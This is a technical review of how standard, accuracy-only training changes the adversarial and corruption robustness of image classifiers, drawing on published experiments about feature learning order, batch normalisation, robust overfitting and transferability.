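# How accuracy-only training changes robustness: evidence and explanations from image, text and tabular models

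## What robustness means and how it is measured during training

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its robustness is the extent to which its answers stay correct when the input changes slightly. The change may come from an adversary searching for an alteration that causes an error, or from ordinary accidents such as blur and sensor noise. Developers train most classifiers only on unaltered examples and judge them mainly by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples classified correctly. A model can have high clean accuracy and still misclassify a picture that looks identical, to people, to one it classifies correctly.

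Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To measure how accuracy-only training changes robustness, researchers can train a model only for accuracy on clean data, attack every checkpoint in the same way, and check whether the last one withstands the attack less well than an early one.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, ran this comparison on graph networks that classify documents in a citation network by subject. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured accuracy on the clean test documents, and again after an attack that altered the links between documents. Clean accuracy rose and then levelled off. Accuracy under attack also rose at first, but then peaked and fell as training continued. The rest of this report covers whether image, text and tabular models follow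 the same pattern, and what would cause the fall.

### The accuracy-only objective

Accuracy-only training, also called standard training, looks for the model parameters θ that minimise an average over the N training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. The quantity inside the sum is the cross-entropy loss, which is about 0.69 when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 when it assigns 0.99.

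This formula evaluates a model only on the unmodified training examples. Two models that give identical probabilities on all N examples get the same value, even if one keeps its answer everywhere in the neighbourhood of each example and the other switches after a tiny change to the input. A model's behaviour between the training points depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the patterns in the data. The formula therefore doesn't imply that robustness will decline, but it doesn't penalise a decline either.

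Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a different objective beside this one:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

L is the loss and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Before each update, adversarial training searches for the change δ in S that gives the highest loss, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered example. This report uses adversarially trained models only for comparison.

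Ennadir and colleagues also derived a mathematical bound on how far an attack can move a network's output. For a network with T layers after t epochs, the bound is the attacker's budget times a product over the layers, in which each layer contributes

$$2^{t}\lVert W_0\rVert + 2^{t+1}\lVert W_*\rVert$$

$W_0$ is the layer's initial weights and $W_*$ is the weights toward which training converges. The bound grows with t, and the authors take this as an explanation of their measured curves, but it is weak support, and the curves themselves are better evidence. In a two-layer network, the powers of two alone multiply the bound by about a million in ten epochs, and a rising upper bound is little evidence that the quantity it limits also rises. A small learning rate makes the bound grow much more slowly, and if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, which the loss of a deep network is not),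 the part of the bound that depends on the initial weights shrinks with time.

### Attacks, budgets and corruptions

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a model classifies an input x correctly, then another input z is an adversarial example when the model assigns it to a different class, it lies within a distance ε of x, and it is a valid input. For an image, valid means that every pixel value is between black and full brightness. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget.

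Everything depends on how one measures distance. Under the L-infinity norm the budget caps the change to each single number in the input:

$$\max_j |z_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon$$

Image files normally store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move every value by one step, up or down. The L2 norm caps the total length of the change instead:

$$\sqrt{\sum_j (z_j - x_j)^2} \le \varepsilon$$

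An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could change one of these numbers by half the brightness range, or change every number by about 2.3/255 of that range.

To find an adversarial example, an attacker who knows the model's weights can use its input gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value must move for the loss to rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full budget in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

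$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

1. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. It moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. The projection Π pulls any value that has gone outside the budget back to the edge.
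5. The attack repeats steps 2 to 4, often 10 or 20 times, and then checks the model's answer.

With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, it goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108.

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test examples for which no change within the budget causes an error. Computing this exactly is intractable for all but small networks, so researchers instead report the share that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *RobustBench* points out that this figure is only an upper bound. If PGD fails to fool the model on some image, a better attack may still succeed, and the published figure is then too high.

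AutoAttack is designed to lower that ceiling on measured robust accuracy without manual tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the examples that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth queries the model without using gradients. One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. Croce and Hein made this change because the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero when a model is almost certain of its answer, which stops plain PGD from making progress. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, nearly all designed to be robust, it lowered the reported robust accuracy in almost every case, and by more than 10% for 13 of them.

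Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy on images altered by blur, noise, fog and similar changes at several levels of severity. No adversary chooses these changes. The model only has to handle the ones each image happens to receive, whereas under attack an image counts against the model if any change within the budget causes an error. One kind of robustness can therefore fall during training while the other holds steady or improves.

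### Comparing one checkpoint with another

A loss of robustness is hard to detect by plotting robust accuracy against training time, because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. An image counts as correct under attack only if the model also classifies it correctly before the attack. At the start of training, clean accuracy is near chance, so robust accuracy is near chance or lower, and it must rise at first if it is ever to exceed chance.

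Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, write the relation as a product:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

The attack success rate counts only the examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. One minus that rate is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, which equals robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Here are three invented checkpoints of a model with ten equally common classes.

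| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guesser | 10% | 10% | all |
| Early model | 60% | 30% | half |
| Late model | 95% | 19% | a fifth |

The constant guesser gives every image the same answer, so no attack can change its accuracy of one in ten. This makes it the most robust model possible by surviving share, even though it is useless, but it has the lowest robust accuracy of the three. The early model has the highest robust accuracy and the second-highest surviving share.

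When robust accuracy falls, some images that the early model classified correctly under attack must now be misclassified under attack. Out of 1,000 test images, the early model classifies 300 correctly under attack and the late model 190, so there must be at least 110 such images. The surviving share, however, can fall without any image becoming more fragile. Suppose the late model still classified all 300 of those images correctly under attack and had also learned to classify 350 difficult ones, all of which the attack could break. Its robust accuracy would still be 30%, but its surviving share would have dropped from 50% to about 32%. Robust accuracy can also rise just because a model learns to classify, which accounts for all of the threefold increase between the guesser and the early model.

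Either figure therefore needs to be read alongside clean accuracy. An even better approach is to follow a fixed set of images that both checkpoints classify correctly when clean, which removes the effect of newly learned examples, but few studies do this. Ennadir and colleagues, aware that attacked accuracy alone can mislead, also plotted the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. For the three invented checkpoints, that gap would be 0, 30 and 76 percentage points. It grows for the same mixture of reasons that makes the surviving share fall.

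### Why 1/255 and 8/255 give different pictures

Researchers usually test defended image models at much larger budgets than those at which an ordinary model shows a decline. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models, uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs. At 8/255, the defended CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep 27% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack.

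Ordinary models keep none of their accuracy under attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 both ordinarily and adversarially. The ordinary version reached 95.09% clean accuracy, and the version trained adversarially at 8/255 reached 84.07%. The table gives their accuracy under attack, in per cent.

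| Model and attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, FGSM | 62.42 | 47.46 | 34.76 | 21.11 |
| Ordinary, PGD with 20 steps | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, AutoAttack | 27.78 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Adversarially trained, AutoAttack | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 |

At a budget of 8/255, the ordinary model has no robust accuracy at the end of training, and there is little reason to expect much more from its earlier checkpoints once they have learned to classify at all. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) followed PGD step by step at a budget of 0.1 and found that a model trained on clean data mostly failed at the first of 20 updates. If robust accuracy is near zero from early in training, it has little room to decline. At 1/255, the same kind of model still classifies a good part of its inputs correctly under attack, so a decline can be measured.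 Studies of ordinary training mostly find robustness falling at budgets of about this size.

The same floor appears in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which compares the robustness of classifiers with how much of their training data an attacker can reconstruct. The paper measures accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, but its regressions use 0.0025 and two smaller budgets, all below 1/255, because the larger budget was judged too uninformative.

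Hou and Liu's figures also show that the choice of attack matters a lot when the budget is small. At 1/255, the ordinary model's surviving share is 61% under PGD and 29% under AutoAttack. The two results are much closer for defended models. At 4/255, one ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scored 56.1% under 100-step PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Step size may explain part of the ordinary model's gap, since a step that suits 8/255 overshoots badly at 1/255. A curve measured with PGD at a small budget can be far above the true one. The error may also vary between checkpoints, and a weak attack can even make robustness appear to recover late in training, as *Strength in Numbers* (2018) found with five-step attacks.

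Attacks with small budgets are more dangerous than those with larger ones when a human operator looks at the same images as the model, because the operator is less likely to notice them. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people a mixture of clean and attacked bird photographs and asked which ones had been tampered with. People almost always missed changes of 1/255, but they spotted more than 80% of changes of 8/255.

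Redgrave and Czajka also attacked ordinary models with AutoAttack. Their ResNet-18 had 91.67% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 39.15% under attack at 1/255, a surviving share of about 43%. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, was more accurate but had a smaller surviving share. The two teams also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so this comparison can't establish that robustness declines during training. That requires comparing checkpoints from a single run.

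Even a budget of 1/255 is too large for some tasks. On bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the accuracy of Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 73.72% to 0.15% at that budget. An image of this size contains 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so changing every value by one brightness step produces a perturbation seven times as large in L2 norm. The task is also harder, with 200 species to tell apart, and these results alone cannot separate the effect of image size from that of difficulty. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues isolated the effect of resolution by training models on the same images at four resolutions. Successful attacks generally needed less distortion per pixel as the resolution rose. No single small budget therefore suits every dataset, and a study that reports no decline in robustness at 1/255 on large images may have found none because accuracy under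 attack was already near zero.

The same architecture can be highly accurate on CIFAR-10 and far more robust than accuracy-only training makes it. When Hou and Liu trained the network adversarially with a perturbation budget of 1/255, it reached 93.09% clean accuracy and 83.65% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Compared with accuracy-only training, clean accuracy was two points lower and accuracy under attack was about 56 points higher.

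### Robust overfitting

A better-known decline in robustness occurs during adversarial training, and it is easy to confuse with the decline under accuracy-only training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robustness on test images got worse if adversarial training went on too long. On ImageNet, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, robust test error rose from a low of 62.7% to an average of 85.5% over the last five epochs, with a wide spread of 8.87 points. Robust accuracy therefore fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, robust test error rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. Saving the model at its most robust point matched the gains of nearly all the newer training algorithms of the time.

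This is called robust overfitting because the model has learned to resist attacks on the particular images it trained on. Training minimises the loss on attacked training images, and that loss keeps falling, but the improvement does not carry over to attacked test images.

Accuracy-only training never computes the loss on an attacked image, so there is no robust fit to the training set that could fail to carry over to test images, and no obvious reason for robustness to decline on test images but not on training images. Clean test accuracy, which the procedure does aim to improve, usually keeps rising or levels off. In both robust overfitting and accuracy-only training, an earlier checkpoint may be more robust than the last one, and stopping early may help. But an explanation of robust overfitting has to account for a gap between training and test data, whereas the decline under accuracy-only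 training concerns a property that the objective never included.

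## The order in which image classifiers learn features

An accuracy-only objective doesn't determine whether robustness rises or falls, so any explanation of a decline has to come from what a network learns early in training and what it learns late. One popular explanation is that an image classifier first learns patterns that a small change can't remove, such as the shape of a cat's ears, and later adds faint patterns that improve accuracy but that an attacker can reverse. Clean accuracy would then keep rising while each decision depended more on patterns an attacker can control.

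### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined the terms for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. It need not match anything a person would notice in the picture. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label y:

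$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the most damaging change δ that the budget allows on each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even at γ = 0, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

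Two invented examples show how robust and non-robust features differ. Each is a single pixel value, measured in brightness steps above or below its average. The first averages +12 in one class and −12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 60 within each class. The second averages +4 and −4, with a standard deviation of 20. After scaling, both have a usefulness of about 0.20. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps can push each value 8 steps the wrong way, which leaves the first feature with a correlation of about 0.07 and the second with −0.20, so only the first is robust. Robustness depends on the budget, however, because with a budget of 3 steps the second feature would keep a correlation of about 0.05 and count as robust too.

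In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and takes the sign of the sum. Accuracy-only training provides no basis for favoring either of the two invented features, because both predict the label equally well on clean data.

### Training sets built from one kind of feature

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the robust dataset, they first trained a network adversarially, assuming it would use mainly robust features. They then paired each training image with a second image, chosen without regard to label, and adjusted the second image's pixels until both images produced similar activations in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Any features the robust network doesn't use come from the second image, so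 they should carry no information about that label. The team built a non-robust dataset the same way from an ordinary network.

They then trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with L2 budgets for the attacks.

| Training data and method | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
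| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The network in the third row was trained without any attacked images, yet it classified almost half the test images correctly under attack. Much longer attacks lowered its accuracy by no more than two points. Fragility therefore depends on the patterns in the training data as well as on the training procedure. This network still performs far worse than the one in the second row, partly because the altered images it was trained on differ from ordinary photographs. Under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.25, a network trained on the robust dataset classified 62% of new images correctly when they were altered in the same way as the training images.

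Ilyas and colleagues also built a stricter dataset, in which they intended only non-robust features to be useful. They changed each photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, a picture of a dog might therefore seem wrongly labelled "cat". Networks trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs when the new class was chosen at random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule determined it from the original class. Guessing would give 10%.

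The fixed rule gives more convincing evidence, even though its accuracy is lower. With random labels, a little information from robust features can leak into the altered images. With the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would put ordinary dogs in the wrong class, so leakage can only lower accuracy. When an adversarially trained network generated the small changes instead, accuracy fell to 25.2% and 5.8%.

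These results are good evidence that non-robust features exist and that ordinary networks use them, but they don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* itself cites constructed examples that exploit no non-robust feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the noise-like patterns should be called useful, because we would then expect a network to learn good representations from them alone. Robust and non-robust features may not be cleanly separate either, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats them as entangled.

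All of these comparisons use fully trained networks, so they can explain why a standard network is fragile at the end of training but can't show when it began to rely on non-robust features. The results would be the same if it had relied on them from the first epoch.

### Gradient similarity during training

The claim about order comes from Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, who argue that networks mainly learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. To separate fragility from clean accuracy, they used a measure that they call local input gradient similarity:

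$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot \nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right]$$

Here ν is a small random change, normally Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at the image and at its noisy copy. It equals 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Benz and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the network relies mostly on robust features, because earlier work had linked robustness to how close a network is to linear around each input.

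They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, the similarity stayed close to 1 throughout. In standard training, it fell as training went on, and it also fell when they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise or adversarial changes. They plotted robust accuracy for the same runs, but the decline they describe and use as evidence for the order of learning is in the similarity.

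The similarity depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length, so it can't show on its own how robust a classifier is. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the same direction for every input of a given class. The similarity is therefore exactly 1 however fragile the classifier is, and it would stay at 1 even if robust accuracy collapsed during training. The similarity can also be high for a network that has learned nothing useful. A network trained on the randomly relabelled pictures stayed at chance for about 25 epochs, and the similarity rose before accuracy did, then dropped quickly once the network began to classify.

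An intervention by Benz and colleagues gives better support for the measure. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded high similarity, and robust accuracy rose by a large margin with little effect on clean accuracy. Similarity and robustness are therefore connected, at least in networks of this kind. A fall in similarity makes a fall in robustness more likely, but it is not a measurement of robustness.

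### Two cues that predict different classes

A second experiment by Benz and colleagues gives more direct evidence about order. They built a training set in which each image has the robust features of one class and the non-robust features of another. For example, they took a picture from the robust dataset with the visible features of a dog, made a small change that gave it the non-robust features of a cat, and labelled it "cat". They shifted the classes in the same way throughout, so either set of features was enough to predict the training label.

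An ordinary test photograph of a dog has both the visible shape of a dog (the robust cue) and the faint patterns of one (the non-robust cue). A network that relies on the shape labels it "cat", because dog shapes had that label in training, while a network that relies on the faint patterns labels it "dog". We can therefore track reliance on each cue over time by counting the answers of each kind.

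With batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, the robust cue dominated at first. Accuracy on it climbed to around 80% within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Accuracy on the non-robust cue rose slowly, levelled off and ended higher. The same pattern appeared when the experiment started from ordinary photographs instead of pictures from the robust dataset.

This is the best evidence for "robust first" because it doesn't depend on any assumption about gradients. But Benz and colleagues also conclude that the network forgets most of the robust features it learned, and the curves can't establish that. Each test photograph gets a single answer, so when more answers follow one cue, fewer can follow the other. Suppose the robust cue adds 3 points to the score for "cat" throughout training, while the non-robust cue adds 1 point to "dog" early on and 4 points later.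 The answer switches from "cat" to "dog" even though the robust cue still adds 3 points.

The same invented numbers show how robust accuracy could fall in ordinary training without any forgetting. On normal data both cues favour the correct class, so the margin between the two classes grows from 3 + 1 = 4 points to 3 + 4 = 7, and the network looks more certain. If an attacker reverses only the non-robust cue, the margin falls from 3 − 1 = 2 points to 3 − 4 = −1. The network then misclassifies a photograph that it classified correctly under the same attack early in training.

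Ordinary training may not follow those numbers. In this experiment, the non-robust cue came from changes made to every picture specifically to produce a particular answer from a standard network. In natural photographs such cues may be weaker or less regular, and the switch could come later or remain incomplete. The experiment shows which cue the network learned first and that the other could overtake it, but it doesn't measure how much robust accuracy an ordinary network loses as a result.

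### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network. For each channel (one of the patterns that a layer detects), it subtracts the mean μ over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation σ, then applies a scale a and a shift b, both of which the network learns:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = a\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Networks train faster and usually reach higher accuracy with batch normalisation. In the conflicting-cue experiment, it also determined which cue the network used. Without it, the network relied on the robust cue throughout training and ignored the non-robust one. On the randomly relabelled pictures, where only non-robust features predict the label, the accuracy of the network without batch normalisation never rose above 10%.

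On ordinary data, Benz and colleagues found that normalisation raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. The table gives their results in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25. VGG is an older family of image networks, and SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Network and data | Clean, without | Robust, without | Clean, with | Robust, with |
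|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, SVHN | 95.42 | 63.91 | 96.27 | 51.22 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.89 | 34.01 | 93.70 | 28.61 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.15 | 29.24 | 95.60 | 9.15 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.51 | 30.44 | 70.50 | 16.79 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.60 | 28.00 | 76.54 | 19.50 |

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of correct answers that survive the attack drops from 32% to 10%. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this drop. Layer normalisation, a related method that doesn't depend on the batch, gave the same network 90.37% clean and 7.24% robust accuracy, both lower than with no normalisation.

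The measured effect of normalisation on robustness depends on the attack. When Benz and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in PGD with one based on the gap between class scores, the robust accuracy of the ResNet-50 without normalisation fell from 29.24% to 17.09%, while the normalised one kept 8.72%. This reduced the advantage of the network without normalisation from 20 points to about 8. Under a one-step attack at 4/255, the ranking reversed, and normalisation appeared to raise the robust accuracy of VGG-16 from 23.26% to 51.28%. Benz and colleagues attribute this to normalised networks being less linear, which makes a single gradient a poor guide to the loss a few brightness steps away. Networks may also become less linear during standard training, which could lead weak attacks to overestimate the robustness of later checkpoints.

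A network without normalisation relies partly on non-robust features when it trains on ordinary photographs. It keeps only 29% of its accuracy at a perturbation budget where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps over 80%. The clear-cut result of the conflicting-cue experiment therefore exaggerates what happens in practice.

Among ordinary corruptions, normalisation made VGG-16 less robust to random noise but more robust to fog and changes in contrast. Benz and colleagues propose that noise mainly damages non-robust features, while fog and contrast changes mainly damage robust ones. If so, the normalised networks coped better with fog and contrast changes because they depend less on robust features. This fits earlier findings that adversarial training, which favours robust features, helps against noise but hurts against fog and contrast changes. However, instance normalisation did especially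 well under contrast changes, and this may instead be because it rescales each image separately, which undoes much of the change in contrast.

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) tested what becomes of robust features in a finished network in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*. They took a ResNet-20 after standard training on CIFAR-10, froze everything except its batch-normalisation layers, and trained those adversarially. The learned scales and shifts in these layers make up 0.15% of the network's parameters. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 0.2% to 29.5%, while clean accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%. When the other layers had random weights, the same adversarial training reached only 2% robust accuracy.

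Standard training must therefore leave features in the network that a small adjustment can use to produce some robustness, apparently mostly by turning down the more fragile channels. This is hard to reconcile with wholesale forgetting. But it doesn't prove that the network still had intact robust features, since the adjusted layers could have combined several fragile patterns into a sturdier one. Full adversarial training reached 41.6%, so the standard network lacked some of what a robust network needs.

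### Two theories that predict opposite orders

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, arrived at "robust first" by a mathematical route. An extremely wide network, trained in very small steps, behaves like a kernel machine, a model that classifies a new image by its similarity to each training image. The table of similarities between training images, Θ, splits into independent directions $v_i$, each with an eigenvalue $λ_i$ that gives its size. Each direction contributes one feature to the final prediction:

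$$f^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,\mathcal{X})^{\top} v_i v_i^{\top}\,\mathcal{Y}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the training images and their labels, and the features sum to the full prediction. Gradient descent fits the directions with the largest eigenvalues first, and a simple linear model shows why.

This approach allows every feature to be tested separately. Tsilivis and Kempe measured how well each one classified held-out images by itself and how well it withstood a one-step attack, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many of the others predicted the class well on clean images but failed under attack. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

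Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked robust accuracy in wide two-layer networks trained to separate cars from planes, and found that it eventually fell to 0% under attack as training continued. This is more direct evidence of declining robustness than a change in gradient similarity, but it comes from an easy two-class task and from networks chosen to behave like kernels. They also show that the kernel changes substantially during training in the networks people use in practice, so features measured against a fixed kernel may not match what such a network has learned. Discarding the non-robust features didn't produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

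The opposite order has a proof too. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, consider images made of many patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and many contain a weak, non-robust one. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network under standard training ends up accurate but fragile, because the non-robust feature grows faster from the start. If A and B are the network's weights on the robust and the non-robust feature, then early in training each step adds amounts proportional to

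$$A^2\sum_{\text{robust}} \alpha_p^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust}} \beta_p^3$$

where $α_p$ and $β_p$ are the strengths of the features in each patch. In their simulation, one patch had a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen had a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature wins. Had the robust feature had a strength of 3, its sum would have been 27 and the advantage would have gone the other way.

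The theorem doesn't settle which order holds in photographs, because the order it derives follows from its assumption that non-robust features are numerous enough to outweigh the robust ones. Both theories imply that a network first learns whichever features give the largest combined signal, and that resistance to attack matters only to the extent that it coincides with a larger signal.

Li and Li also tracked real networks during training on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and report that standard training mainly learned non-robust features. They tested each network as it trained on images rebuilt from the representations of a standard network and an adversarially trained one. The results are weak evidence against a brief robust phase in the first few epochs, because a standard network comes to resemble a finished standard network as it trains, and images rebuilt from a finished standard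 network can also contain robust features.

More recent papers give less direct evidence about the order. *Ignition Phase* (2025) found that an initial period of standard training speeds up the adversarial training that follows. The network must therefore learn something in that period that helps it become robust, though not necessarily robust features. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) found that the first layers of a network responded most similarly to clean and corrupted images early in training, and less similarly later.

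### Learning-rate cuts and transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Benz and colleagues found that examples made on a ResNet-18 became much better at fooling other networks over the first epochs of its training, then gradually worse. They took the later decline as another sign that non-robust features had displaced robust ones, since robust features should carry over better between networks.

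Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, dispute that explanation. They use transfer, or how often examples made on one network fool another, as a proxy for how similar the two networks' internal representations are. If a network moves from robust to non-robust features, it should grow less similar to networks trained on the robust dataset and more similar to networks trained on the non-robust ones, and the two similarity curves should cross.

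Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and used its checkpoints to craft adversarial examples against four other networks. One of these had been trained on the robust dataset and three on different non-robust datasets, including both sets of relabelled pictures. Examples from the same early epoch worked best against all four. They also trained the first network on either the robust or the non-robust dataset and tested its examples against ten ordinary networks. In both cases, the success rate again peaked early and then declined. By this measure, early networks resemble both robust-feature and non-robust-feature networks more than late ones do.

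The companion test is weaker than it looks because its non-robust dataset was rebuilt from an ordinary network's representation and, as Benz and colleagues point out, contains both robust and non-robust features. Gubri and colleagues left the relabelled pictures out of this test because training on them was unstable. The test with four target networks doesn't have this problem, but its attack budget varied between targets, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their heights. We also couldn't tell from these curves if the balance between a network's own robust and non-robust features shifted while it became less similar to both kinds of target.

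The timing of the peak suggests another cause, a cut in the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and developers commonly cut it during training. Gubri and colleagues trained for 150 epochs and cut the rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. For each of the ten ordinary target networks, transfer was best between epochs 51 and 55. When they instead made a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, a peak followed each time, although the one after epoch 25 was smaller. At a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak. On ImageNet, with cuts at epochs 30 and 60, the best epoch again came soon after a cut for eight of ten targets. For the other two, both vision transformers, transfer levelled off.

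Their alternative explanation relies on sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the network's weights w change slightly:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert \le r} L(w+v) - L(w)$$

They describe the loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce from one side to the other. Just after a cut in the learning rate, the weights settle toward the floor, measured sharpness drops abruptly, and transfer peaks. As training continues, the loss keeps falling, but the weights move into narrow holes where the loss is very low and the representation is specific to that one network. Sharpness slowly rises again and transfer declines.

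Gubri and colleagues found support for this account by training networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises sharp solutions directly. On CIFAR-10, examples transferred from these networks had an average success rate of 77.3%, compared with 56.6% for a fully trained ordinary network and 67.7% for the best early checkpoint. Stronger versions of the method improved transfer further but sometimes lowered clean accuracy, so better classification doesn't explain the gain. Stronger weight decay, another common regularisation method, made transfer worse.

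This is strong evidence about transfer but much weaker evidence about robustness. Transfer is how often a network's adversarial examples fool other networks, whereas robustness is how often the network withstands attacks on itself. A network could become more specialised, so that its adversarial examples fooled other networks less often, while its own robust accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Gubri and colleagues set out to explain transfer and didn't measure the robust accuracy of their checkpoints.

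Their results are also compatible with the order that Benz and colleagues found. In the conflicting-cue experiment, the robust cue reached its peak within a few epochs. The important comparison in *Going Further* is between epochs in the low fifties and epoch 150, and an early shift toward non-robust features could be long over by then. Classifiers could learn robust features first, in the opening epochs, and the loss of transfer a hundred epochs later could be unrelated.

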